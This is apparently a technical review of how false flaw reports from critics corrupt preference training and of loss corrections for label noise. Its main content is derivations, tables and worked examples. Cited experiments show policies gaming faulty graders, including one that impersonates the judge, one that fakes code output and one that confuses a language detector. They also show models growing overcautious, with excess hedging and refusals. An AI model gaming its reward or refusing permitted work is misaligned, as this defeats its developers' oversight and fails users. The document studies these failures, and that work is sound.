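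Models may be especially likely to become overcautious on hard questions. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Under Yue and Vance's scoring rule, answering one of the hardest problems would improve a model's expected score only if the model were at least 98% sure of its answer.

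The experiment still differs considerably from critique-informed comparisons because it used small models, very short answers and a fixed reward for abstaining. Leaving a claim out of a long answer is somewhat like saying "I don't know" to one question, so a policy might learn to drop the kinds of claim a critic tends to flag. Yue and Vance did not test open-ended writing, and their one refusal task could not show whether the effect carries over because the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories.

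### Cheaper ways to avoid a false rejection

A policy can sometimes escape false rejections without becoming cautious. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using deliberately faulty checkers to grade them. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first nearly all correct answers failed. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models still got better at arithmetic, but later than they would have with a correct checker.

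A milder fault, in which the checker rejected correct answers containing a common piece of mathematical formatting, had less effect. The models first stopped using that formatting and then learned the task almost as well as usual. The researchers planted the false rejections, which fully explain both changes in behaviour. The models lost little because they could give the same answer in another language or format.

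Hedging is worse for the user because it removes information. The policy may still lose little reward by hedging, since missing detail lowers its reward only if raters notice and mind. Abstaining did not help in the arithmetic task because the checker gave no credit for it. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejected every answer in some domain, the model would learn nothing there, because no answer would earn more than another. Yue and Vance's models were in nearly that situation with former-state capitals, except that "I don't know" still earned half a point.

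Real false rejections can do more lasting harm than these planted ones. One experiment in *Checking the Checkers* compared training on a rule-based checker's natural errors with training after the researchers repaired its false rejections. The repairs raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. The score measures accuracy, so some of those false rejections may have slowed learning without making the model more cautious.

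Egashira and colleagues also studied when a policy finds an error it can exploit. For this they used wrongful acceptances, giving full marks to any response that contained a chosen word or three-token phrase. Two properties mattered. One was how often the phrase appeared before training. The other was its conditional advantage, the average amount by which responses containing the phrase beat the other responses to the same problem when a correct checker graded them:

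| | Phrase goes with better answers | Phrase goes with worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Spreads, and accuracy stops improving too early | Spreads, and accuracy collapses |
| Rare before training | Can still spread along with correct answers | Usually fades before the policy exploits it |

The word "Certainly" belonged in the top left cell. The model began its responses with it, then reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The word "python" belonged in the top right cell. To use it, the model wrote text that looked like code and made up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy under a correct checker was 85.6%.

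A policy would probably learn to hedge easily if false reports of mistakes led to higher rewards for hedged answers, because chat models already hedge often and cautious answers seldom contain outright mistakes. This is a guess based on an arithmetic experiment, but it agrees with the earlier covariance result that a behaviour can grow only if the starting policy sometimes shows it.

### Why search tolerates more errors than training

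*The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied critics that guide a search. A program had eight rounds to find a good option among 96 ways to build a prediction model. In each round, a language model commented on the results so far and named the next option to try. The program kept the best option it had found.

Advice from Llama-3.1-8B made the final result worse than choosing options at random on seven of eight datasets. The researchers measured quality by AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest loss was 0.245, while even perfect advice could have gained less than 0.01. Newer and larger critics did less damage, though not consistently.

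Du and colleagues tested which errors mattered by corrupting choices made by a sound method of selecting options. Replacing every choice with a random one lowered AUC by less than 0.005. Deliberately bad choices seriously hurt performance, but on the main datasets this happened only once they made up about 60 to 90% of the total.

A simple model explains the difference. Suppose that in each round the critic picks the best of $m$ random options with probability $q$, wastes the round with probability $\beta$, and otherwise chooses at random. A round is then worth, on average, this many random tries:

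$$1 + q(m - 1) - \beta$$

The critic can help only if $q(m-1)$ is greater than $\beta$, and even that isn't always enough. With $q = \beta = 0.3$ and $m = 3$, a round is worth 1.3 random tries. But if half of all options share the top score, the critic finds one of them in 46% of rounds, compared with 50% for random choice.

In training, as in search, the direction of errors matters more than their number, but training lacks search's tolerance for them. Search measures the real quality of each option and keeps the best one found so far, so bad advice wastes a round but can't undo earlier progress. A policy trained on comparisons has no such protection, because wrong preferences change the reward model and the policy then moves toward whatever that model scores highly.

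When Du and colleagues gave the search 20 rounds and 250 options, the harm from the weak critic almost disappeared. By contrast, training a reward model on more comparisons with the same one-sided errors would only make it more certain of the wrong preference. The study's critics also gave bad advice about what to try next, which is not quite the same as reporting false flaws. Du and colleagues leave the extension to preference-based training for future work.

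### Caution that has other causes

A trained model can be cautious for several reasons, and observing its caution isn't enough to identify the cause. Raters may like hedged answers, developers may want refusals, or preferred answers may contain more hedges for some unrelated reason.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found an example of the last kind while studying something else. They trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer was always preferred. The politer answers also happened to contain 37% more hedging words. On a separate set of 799 pairs, the correlation between the two answers' difference in hedging and their difference in score was 0.07 before training and 0.26 afterwards.

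So a reward model can learn hedging as a cue from a fairly small dataset in which nobody set out to reward it. The result comes from the preference for politeness that the researchers imposed, not from false reports. The correlation is modest, and it may partly reflect other features, since the politer answers were also 29% longer and often less specific. If false reports made hedged answers win more often, a reward model could presumably learn the same cue, but Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on these scores, so their experiment cannot show how much the policy would then hedge.

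In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, which helped make an earlier assistant evasive. The crowdworkers were not working from critiques, so their own preferences explain these ratings.

Over-refusal in more recent models often starts with a deliberate safety policy that the models apply too broadly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with refusals. Afterwards, two of them resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but their rejection rate for harmless requests that sounded toxic rose above 20%. Each refusal in the training data was correct, but the models had generalized from the wrong features, as Llama did with former states.

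*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this explanation. It extracts the phrases in harmful training requests that come to trigger refusals, then adds harmless requests containing similar phrases to the training data. This generally reduced over-refusal far more than adding ordinary harmless requests did, which suggests that a lack of such examples caused much of the problem and that it can arise even without critic errors.

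Developers can also train against caution. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model, the reward model's safety data included harmless requests with both a helpful response and an unnecessary refusal, and the label always favoured the helpful response. Such data could offset a critic's bias toward refusal, at least on the kinds of request it covers, but would not stop a model from answering with fewer or weaker claims.

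The grounding and factuality rewards described earlier are closer to the penalty in the worked pair, and they made some models' answers shorter or less informative. But they gave little or no credit for completeness, so their design alone is enough to explain the change. Nobody has separated the effect of false reports from that of true ones.

Scoring answers step by step has produced different problems. In one experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, a policy trained on step-level scores lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its answers. This suggests that the policy had learned wording that the reward model scored highly, in addition to any better reasoning. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) used critiques of individual steps as a training reward and found no robust gains, which could have several explanations. Neither result shows whether answers lost detail.

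### The pull toward confident, long answers

Model judges often reward a lack of caution. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, the solver learned to use authoritative language, take mathematical shortcuts and insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge. Reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

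When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once instead of one, the policy learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness and accepted wrong solutions. This experiment involved no critic, but it is a reason for caution about any method in which a weak judge compares answers.

Stronger judges don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with reasoning judges scored well partly by producing adversarial outputs, which exploit a judge's weaknesses. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark graded by a model. This is better evidence that judges can be exploited than that they specifically favor confidence, since adversarial text can take many forms.

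The preference for longer answers is more consistent. The reward model that Puri and Prakash started with already tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.34. Yue and Vance built a grader that favoured long answers, and in all eight runs the trained models wrote longer answers to new questions too. Human judgement has similar weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can encourage convincing answers that contain factual mistakes.

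Lenient judges can also remove caution that a model should have. At its default setting, Yue and Vance's Qwen judge accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Models trained with this judge learned to answer everything. On one set of questions, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 after training with the judge, compared with 11 after training on the answer key. The researchers made the judges stricter for this reason, and the stricter judges produced the refusals. The same judge can therefore make a model overconfident or overcautious, depending on where the developer sets the threshold.

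Raters' taste for detail or confidence could cancel the penalty from false reports. In the worked pair, a taste for detail would have to add about 0.77 points of reward for the detailed answer to win most recorded comparisons with an equally good hedged one. Some raters may well have tastes that strong, but no study has measured both effects on the same comparisons.

Even if a reward model's preference for confident claims offset the effect of false-positive critiques on average, the policy could still get worse. The preference rewards correct and incorrect claims alike, while false-positive critiques penalize correct ones. The policy might keep its usual length and tone but replace claims the critic wrongly flags with claims that merely sound good.

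Yue and Vance's results show that a model's overall abstention rate can hide overcaution on one kind of question. When trained with the Qwen judge set to accept as many answers as the answer key, Llama abstained on 26% of new questions, only slightly above the 19% when trained on its own majority answers. But it refused to answer 42% of the questions about former-state capitals that it knew, compared with 11% when trained on its majority answers.

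## The case for correcting the loss function, and what each correction assumes

A developer who knows how often labels flip can adjust the training loss to account for it. The reward model then learns roughly the scores it would have learned from clean labels, without anyone having to find individual mistakes or replace the critic. The mathematics is sound, but most of these corrections assume that a pair's flip rate is the same whichever answer is better, and false flaw reports tend to violate that assumption.

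In the formulas below, $z$ is the first answer's score minus the second's. When the label favors the first answer, the loss is $\ell(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$, the usual logistic loss. When it favors the second, the loss is $\ell(-z)$. A flip rate that is the same whichever answer is better is written $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are still the separate rates for the two directions.

### Backward correction and robust DPO

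Natarajan and colleagues change the loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. If labels flip with probability $f$ in both directions, a label for the first answer now costs

$$\tilde{\ell}(z) = \frac{(1-f)\,\ell(z) - f\,\ell(-z)}{1 - 2f}$$

and a label for the second costs $\tilde{\ell}(-z)$. Suppose the first answer is the clean winner. The dataset records a win for it with probability $1-f$ and a loss with probability $f$, so the average cost is

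$$(1-f)\,\tilde{\ell}(z) + f\,\tilde{\ell}(-z) = \frac{\big[(1-f)^2 - f^2\big]\,\ell(z) + \big[f(1-f) - f(1-f)\big]\,\ell(-z)}{1-2f}$$

$$= \frac{(1-2f)\,\ell(z)}{1-2f} = \ell(z)$$

Averaged over the label noise, the corrected loss equals the clean loss. In the programming example, the reward model scores program A two points above program B, so a clean label favouring A gives a loss of 0.13. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is −0.54 for a label favouring A and 2.79 for one favouring B. Four labels favouring A and one favouring B give an average of 0.13.

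Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to more than two labels. It multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix of flip probabilities. They named it backward correction because this multiplication takes one step back through the noise.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the same formula to preferences. DPO has no separate reward model, so the score of an answer is $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely training has made it. They call the result robust DPO and show that the same loss works for an ordinary reward model. The logistic loss has the property that $\ell(-z) = \ell(z) + z$, which makes the corrected version easier to read:

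$$\tilde{\ell}(z) = \ell(z) - \frac{f}{1-2f}\,z$$

The correction adds a fixed bonus to the ordinary loss for every point by which the recorded winner outscores the loser. Under the ordinary loss, a label has almost no effect on training once the model strongly agrees with it. With the bonus, the label keeps pushing the two scores apart, with a gradient of at least 1/3 at a flip rate of 20% and at least 2 at 40%. The bonus strengthens wrong labels as much as right ones, so the method relies on right ones being more common. If each pair has only one label and the network is large enough to memorize them all, the loss has no minimum and the score differences can grow without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that the policy's parameters stay within fixed bounds.

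The corrected loss also varies more from label to label than the ordinary one. For a pair in which the clean winner leads by $z$ points, its variance is

$$\frac{f(1-f)\,z^2}{(1-2f)^2}$$

With a two-point lead, the standard deviation is 1.3 at a flip rate of 20%, 4.9 at 40% and about 10 at 45%. Near 50%, the labels are almost random, so the correction has to magnify the small signal that remains, and it magnifies the sampling noise too.

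Chowdhury and colleagues point out that dropping the division by $1-2f$ keeps the variance bounded without changing which policy minimizes the loss. But this also weakens the signal by the same factor, so the difficulty remains. Their bound on the trained policy's error grows as $1/(1-2f)$, so robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many comparisons as training on clean labels. Zhu and colleagues derived the same factor for training that ignores the noise. High flip rates may be realistic, since *ROPO* (2024) cites earlier studies that found noise levels of 20 to 40% in preference data.

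Training needs about the same amount of data with or without the correction, so when flips are equally likely in both directions, the correction's main benefit is restoring the size of the gaps between scores.

### Forward correction and label smoothing

Patrini and colleagues also describe a forward correction, which adjusts the model's predictions instead of its losses. The model still predicts the clean preference $\sigma(z)$. The training code then works out what share of recorded labels this preference would produce after the flips,

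$$\hat{q} = (1-f)\,\sigma(z) + f\,\sigma(-z)$$

and charges $-\log \hat{q}$ for a label that favours the first answer and $-\log(1-\hat{q})$ for one that favours the second. With enough data, the loss is lowest when $\hat{q}$ equals the recorded share. If $f$ is right, only the clean preference gives that value.

The forward-corrected loss is biased, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, because its average over the flips differs from the clean loss. Patrini and colleagues prove that this bias does not move the minimum. The forward correction also limits the damage from one bad label, because the loss on any single label is at most $-\log f$, or 1.61 at a flip rate of 20%. In the experiments by Patrini and colleagues, forward correction usually did better than backward.

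Label smoothing looks like backward correction with a plus sign. Chowdhury and colleagues credit its use in DPO, under the name conservative DPO, to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(z) = (1-f)\,\ell(z) + f\,\ell(-z)$$

Because of the change of sign, backward correction and smoothing have opposite effects. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer the first answer and 20% of labels flip, so 68% of the recorded labels favor it. Backward correction brings this back to 80%. Smoothing treats the recorded labels as clean and adds the noise a second time, so the model learns a preference of 61%.

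Smoothing still protects against overconfidence. Once the model gives the recorded winner a probability above $1-f$, the loss pushes the two scores back together. When $f$ is 20%, even a network that memorizes every label can't put more than 1.39 points between two answers. For this purpose, $f$ doesn't have to match the true flip rate.

The losses for robust DPO and label smoothing are easy to confuse. The appendix of the paper by Nishimori and colleagues prints robust DPO with a plus sign, which would make it a rescaled form of label smoothing. It also prints the two smoothing weights in the wrong order, so both errors are probably misprints. But a developer who copied the formulas would get a very different method.

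### Symmetric losses

Some loss functions need no flip rate at all. A loss is symmetric if its values at $z$ and $-z$ always add up to the same constant $K$. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{z})$, is an example with $K = 1$. If the first answer is the clean winner, the average loss over noisy labels is then

$$(1-f)\,\ell(z) + f\,\ell(-z) = (1-2f)\,\ell(z) + fK$$

If $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is the same for every score difference $z$, label noise multiplies the clean loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the reward model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones. The logistic loss doesn't meet this condition, because the sum is 1.39 when the scores are equal and 2.25 when they are two points apart.

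Nishimori and colleagues base their method, SymPO (symmetric preference optimization), on symmetric losses. Their proof allows different error rates for the two answer positions, since these amount to symmetric noise at the average rate, but it assumes that the rates do not depend on the answers' content. *ROPO* combines the sigmoid loss with the logistic loss, and the version of its loss that Nishimori and colleagues tested gives the sigmoid loss 14 times the weight of the logistic loss. The full ROPO method also filters out samples that look noisy.

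Symmetric losses discard information about how strong a preference is. For a single pair, the average loss keeps falling as the model scores the majority's choice further above the other answer, whether 51% or 99% of the recorded labels favor that choice. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their method preserves the order of answers but not the size of the rewards. The size matters if the rewards are later used to train a policy.

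The table compares how strongly a single label affects the score difference under each method. The model already scores the first answer two points above the second, and $f$ is 20%.

| Loss | Pull of a label for the first answer | Pull of a label for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, uncorrected | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Backward correction | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Forward correction | 0.09 | 0.23 |
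| Label smoothing | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under the uncorrected loss, the two-point lead is stable only if 88% of the labels favour the first answer. Backward and forward correction differ in the strength of their updates, but both weight labels for the two answers in the same ratio. Both therefore settle at this lead when 73% of the labels favour the first answer, which is the share left from an 88% preference after 20% of the labels have flipped. Under the sigmoid loss, each label counts equally, so the lead keeps growing as long as a majority of labels favour the first answer.

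### FA-DPO and a flip rate for every pair

All these methods assume one flip rate for the whole dataset. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that this is unrealistic and propose flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO. It uses the forward loss, but estimates a separate rate for each pair with a small logistic regression:

$$f(\text{pair}) = \sigma\big(\omega \cdot h(\text{pair}) + \omega_0\big)$$

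The features $h$ come from each answer's length, its perplexity, and the reward that the policy itself implies for it. Length is included because long answers are tiring to compare. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and improbable text is often hard for people to follow. A small difference in implied reward suggests that the two answers are hard to rank. For each property, the regression uses the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them.

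Training starts with a warm-up for the flip-rate model, then alternates between updating that model and updating the policy. Xu and colleagues rely here on neural networks' known tendency to learn general patterns before memorizing individual wrong labels. This should work for scattered mistakes. But if false reports penalize detailed answers throughout the dataset, that penalty is itself a general pattern that the network may well learn early.

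The theory is also partly circular. One theorem shows that the policy learns the clean preferences if the flip rates are accurate. Another shows that the flip-rate model converges quickly to the right parameters if the policy already predicts the clean preferences. Neither theorem covers the usual starting point, where the policy and the flip-rate model are both wrong.

For false flaw reports, the choice of features matters most. Xu and colleagues chose averages and absolute differences because these stay the same when the two answers trade places, and the order of the answers in a dataset can be arbitrary. The regression can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when one answer is much longer than the other, but not that they are unreliable mainly when the longer answer is the better one. This order-blind rate suits the noise Xu and colleagues have in mind, in which a distraction or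 deliberate tampering corrupts a label after the rater has formed an honest preference.

### Why order-blind corrections keep the same winner

For a single pair, backward and forward correction both estimate the clean share from the recorded share $q$ by solving the same equation. The estimate $\hat{p}$ satisfies

$$\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{q - \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 - 2f}$$

When $f$ is below one half, the denominator is positive, so $\hat{p}$ and $q$ are on the same side of 50%, and the correction only moves the estimate further from 50%. This holds even if $f$ differs between pairs. An answer that wins the recorded majority because of false reports therefore still wins after any correction with order-blind rates below one half. Label smoothing multiplies the recorded lead by $1-2f$ instead of dividing by it, which doesn't change the winner either, and symmetric losses follow the recorded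 majority.

In the worked pair, 60% of raters would prefer the detailed answer, but it wins only 44.5% of the recorded labels. The flip rates are 0.290 and 0.047, with an average of 0.168. Correcting for that average moves the estimate from 44.5% to 41.7%, further from the truth. To see why, substitute the formula for recorded preferences, with $f$ equal to the average of $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat{p} = p - \frac{a-b}{2(1-a-b)}$$

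The correction removes the shrinkage but leaves the bias against the detailed answer, which it divides by $1-a-b$. The result is 18.3 points too low for every value of $p$.

The next table shows the detailed answer's lead, in reward points, for different shares of raters who would really prefer it. The corrections in the third and fourth rows use the average flip rate.

| Training method | 50% prefer it | 60% prefer it | 80% prefer it |
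|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Recorded labels, no correction | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0.31 |
| Label smoothing | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| Backward or forward correction | −0.77 | −0.34 | 0.48 |
| Correction with separate rates | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.39 |

Backward and forward correction help when the better answer has kept its majority, as in the last column, though they recover only part of its lead. When the majority has reversed, they increase the penalty. For example, at $\tau = 0.1$ and a clean preference of 60%, uncorrected training multiplies the policy's odds of giving the hedged answer rather than the detailed one by about 9, while corrected training multiplies them by about 29.

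FA-DPO can avoid this result because it can learn a flip rate above one half. Xu and colleagues call this self-correction, since the label then pulls the scores in the opposite direction. A rate of 78% would turn the recorded 44.5% back into 60%. But the same rate would also apply to other pairs with the same features, including those where the hedged answer is better. If only 40% of raters would prefer the detailed answer, it wins 31% of the recorded labels, and the correction would raise this to 84%. An order-blind rate therefore cannot correct both pairs.

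### A correction with separate rates

The correction that works uses both rates for each pair. In forward form, the predicted share of recorded wins is

$$\hat{q} = (1-a)\,\sigma(z) + b\,\sigma(-z)$$

and the loss is again $-\log\hat{q}$ or $-\log(1-\hat{q})$. The backward form, from Natarajan and colleagues, charges the following amounts for a label that favours the first answer and one that favours the second:

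$$\frac{(1-b)\,\ell(z) - a\,\ell(-z)}{1-a-b}, \qquad \frac{(1-a)\,\ell(-z) - b\,\ell(z)}{1-a-b}$$

They derived it for rates that are the same for every case, but the proof looks at one case at a time, so it also holds when $a$ and $b$ vary between pairs. In the worked pair, either form recovers the clean preference:

$$p = \frac{q - b}{1 - a - b} = \frac{0.445 - 0.047}{0.663} = 0.60$$

The same rates can also be used to weight the labels. In *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, Liu and Tao (2014) multiply the loss on each label by its clean probability divided by its recorded probability. Each recorded win for the detailed answer then counts as 1.35 labels (0.60/0.445), and each recorded win for the hedged answer counts as 0.72. If the rates are accurate, these weights are never negative, so they work with any ordinary loss function.

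To get this result, FA-DPO would need a function of the ordered pair, $g(\text{better}, \text{worse})$, which gives the chance that the recorded label reverses a clean win. Then $a$ is the value of $g$ when the first answer is better, and $b$ is its value when the second is better. In the worked pair, $g$ is the chance that the critic flags only the better answer, multiplied by the chance that the rater believes the report. Adding the signed length difference to FA-DPO's features would not be enough on its own, because the formula uses one rate for both directions. If that rate changed when the answers were swapped, the predicted chances of the two possible labels would generally no longer add up to 100%.

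To rank two answers correctly, a developer needs only the difference between the rates. The detailed answer is truly preferred if its recorded share is above

$$\frac{1 - (a - b)}{2}$$

which is 37.8% here. Natarajan and colleagues use the same threshold in a simpler method that gives different weights to mistakes on the two labels. Rough estimates can be good enough for this purpose. In the worked pair the true difference is 0.243, and any estimate above 0.11 puts the detailed answer first.

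Greatly overestimating the flip rates causes errors of its own. Suppose a developer assumes that the critic makes independent mistakes on each claim, when it actually misjudges either all the claims in an answer or none of them. The true flip rates are then 0.038 in both directions, but the developer corrects for 0.290 and 0.047. If 60% of raters would prefer the hedged answer, the corrected estimate is that 54% prefer the detailed one. The reward model would then have a bias toward detail that was not in the labels.

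### When one score has to fit many comparisons

The argument about order-blind corrections treats each pair separately, as if its score difference could take any value. A real reward model gives each answer one score and uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing the loss on one pair can change the order of the answers in another.

Correcting the loss function sometimes helps. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, false reports flipped 30% of the labels comparing A with C and none of the others, and the reward model wrongly ranked B first. That noise was order-blind, and a correction that applies a 30% rate to that pair alone recovers the clean preferences and ranks A first again. The sigmoid loss also ranks A first, because A still has a majority against each rival and the size of the majority doesn't matter.

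Backward and forward correction can also give different results when scores have to fit several comparisons. Suppose raters compare each of the detailed and hedged answers with a third answer, without a critic. The detailed answer wins 80% of its comparisons with the third and the hedged answer wins 73%, but the hedged answer still wins most of the critique-informed comparisons between the two. If each pair is compared equally often, the uncorrected reward model ranks the hedged answer first.

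Now suppose the developer assigns an order-blind flip rate of 45% to the critique-informed pair. Backward correction magnifies that pair's misleading majority and puts the hedged answer further ahead. Forward correction gives the pair almost no weight, because at that rate almost any preference would produce recorded labels split close to 50/50. The comparisons without a critic then put the detailed answer ahead by about 0.33 points. Forward correction therefore succeeds here only if those comparisons are clean.

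Simple models, typically linear ones, can also do worse than the ideal case. Patrini and colleagues note that even mild symmetric noise can reduce them to nearly random guessing. They also expect corrections to help large networks trained on limited data, even where theory suggests that the networks would not need them. Training for a limited number of steps also departs from the ideal, so Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse preference training after finitely many steps instead of assuming that it has converged.

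### Where the flip rates could come from

Natarajan et al. and Chowdhury et al. both suggest trying several flip rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. This is reasonable if the held-out labels are clean, but if they come from raters who saw the same critic's output, the search favours the flip rate that best reproduces the critic's bias.

Liu and Tao estimate the rates from confident examples, whose clean labels are certain. In the formula for recorded preferences, $q$ rises from $b$ to $1-a$ as the clean share rises from 0 to 100%, so the lowest recorded share in the dataset is an estimate of $b$ and the highest is an estimate of $1-a$. Patrini and colleagues use a similar method for more than two labels.

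Estimating error rates from confident examples works only if all pairs have the same rates. A working program compared with one that doesn't run would be a confident example, but a rater would probably dismiss a false report of a bug in the working program. The estimated rate would then be too low for close comparisons, where false reports do the most harm. Developers could estimate the rates separately for groups of similar pairs, such as those with similar numbers of claims in each answer, but they would need confident examples in every group.

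Collecting more labels for the same pair doesn't separate the clean preference from the noise. A thousand labels would establish fairly precisely that the detailed answer wins 44.5% of the time. But that figure is consistent with a clean preference of 44.5% and no noise, a clean preference of 41.7% and order-blind flips at 16.8%, or a clean preference of 60% and the rates in the worked pair.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that no method can resolve this ambiguity using noisy labels alone. Their proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer the detailed answer, and false reports of errors flip a quarter of its wins. Its recorded share of wins is then 50%. Now suppose only one-third prefer it, and false reports of omissions flip a quarter of the hedged answer's wins. The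 detailed answer's share is again 50%. More data of this kind cannot distinguish the two cases, so any method that gets one right must get the other wrong.

If $a + b$ can be as large as $\rho$ for some pairs, the worst-case error rate of any such method exceeds the best possible one by at least $\rho/16$ on average. This holds even if the dataset contains confident examples, because the rates elsewhere can't be inferred from the rates for those cases. Im and Grigas also prove that ordinary, uncorrected training has an excess error of at most $3\rho$ plus a term that shrinks with more data. They conclude that ordinary training is already optimal, but only in how the error grows with $\rho$. The two bounds differ by a factor of 48, so a better method could still make a large practical difference.

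Their result doesn't rule out corrections that use more information. They list earlier methods that rely on samples cleaned by experts, confidence scores for each label, or assumptions about the structure of the noise. FA-DPO is in the last group because its guarantee depends on flip rates being order-blind.

In critique-informed comparisons, the critiques add useful information to the labels. Suppose the developer generates many critiques of the worked pair and shows each to a different rater. Raters prefer the detailed answer 60% of the time when the critic flags neither answer or both, 12% when it flags only the detailed answer, and 92% when it flags only the hedged one. The labels alone give only the overall average of 44.5%, but a developer who has kept the critiques can separate these cases. This is simple only because every claim in the example is true, so every flag is false. With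 real answers, someone would have to check at least a sample of the critiques.

A developer could create comparisons with a known winner by taking two correct answers, one detailed and one hedged, and planting a serious mistake in the hedged one. The share of labels that still favour the hedged answer is an estimate of $a$. Planting the mistake in the detailed answer instead gives an estimate of $b$. Both estimates may be too low, because the critic can now also point to a real flaw in the worse answer, which makes the rater less likely to choose it.

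The most direct method is to have some raters judge pairs with the critique and others judge the same pairs without it. With 400 comparisons of each kind, a developer could measure the drop from 60% to 44.5% with a margin of error of about 7 points. Estimating both $a$ and $b$ requires measuring the drop in at least two groups of similar pairs. Suppose the detailed answer's share falls from 40% to 31.2% in one group and from 80% to 57.7% in the other. Recorded shares lie on a straight line when plotted against clean ones. The line through these two points is at 0.047 when the clean share is 0%, which is $b$, and at 0.71 when the clean share is 100%, which is $1-a$.

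Removing the whole critique also removes its true reports, so some raters would miss real flaws and their labels would not be clean in the sense used here. A fairer comparison would remove only the false reports, but the developer would need to know which ones are false.

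## Do loss corrections work when errors depend on content?

Loss corrections usually help, or at least do no harm, when researchers flip preference labels at random. Results are more mixed when the errors depend on the content of the answers, as false flaw reports do. No published experiment appears to have tested a correction on critique-informed comparisons, so the evidence comes from other kinds of noise, some much more similar to false flaw reports than others.

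### Random flips

Nishimori and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with several alternatives, including their own SymPO, using preference labels flipped at the same rate for every pair, regardless of which answer was better. The table shows how often a model judge preferred each trained model's answers to reference answers on two public datasets.

| Training method | Anthropic HH, no flips | Anthropic HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
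|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| SymPO (sigmoid loss) | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even though the researchers gave it the true rate of flipped labels. The theory predicts this, because the better answer is still labeled as preferred more often when flips are random.

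SymPO did better than ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, though only partly because it resists noise. It led by 5.2 points with 40% of labels flipped, but it already led by 3.0 points with none flipped. Some of that 3.0-point lead may be due to labeling errors already in the public data. Each score is an average over ten rounds of sampled answers, apparently from one training run per method, so differences of about a point may not be meaningful.

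The advantage was larger in the toy task with handwritten digits, where the network could memorize wrong labels. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy was 80.9% with the sigmoid loss and 66.2% with the logistic loss. But some symmetric losses are hard to train with. The "unhinged" loss, which is a straight line, gave only 77.7% accuracy on clean labels, compared with 89.8% for the logistic loss.

### Corrections for verifier errors

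*Checking the Checkers* covers two studies, by Cai and colleagues and by El Mansouri and colleagues, that correct for verifier errors when the verifier's verdict is the reward. Both assume that wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances each have their own fixed rate, a model called class-conditional noise.

Both studies apply the correction after normalizing rewards within each group, because normalization would undo a correction made earlier. If a correction replaced rewards of 0 and 1 with, say, −0.2 and 1.3, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread would give exactly the same values as the original 0 and 1 would.

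Cai and colleagues used a forward correction that needs only the rate at which a rule-based checker rejects correct answers. They estimated this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the checker's rejections. In one experiment, whether the checker rejected a correct answer depended on the answer's format. The model scored 31.2 when trained with the correction and 20.4 when trained without it.

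This is one of the most encouraging results for loss correction because the noise, like false flaw reports, affects only correct answers, and some kinds more than others. Strictly speaking, a correction with a single flip rate shouldn't be able to remove such noise. Rechecking some of the rejections probably helps a great deal, because it adds information from outside the labels. Im and Grigas proved that noisy labels alone cannot reveal flip rates that depend on content.

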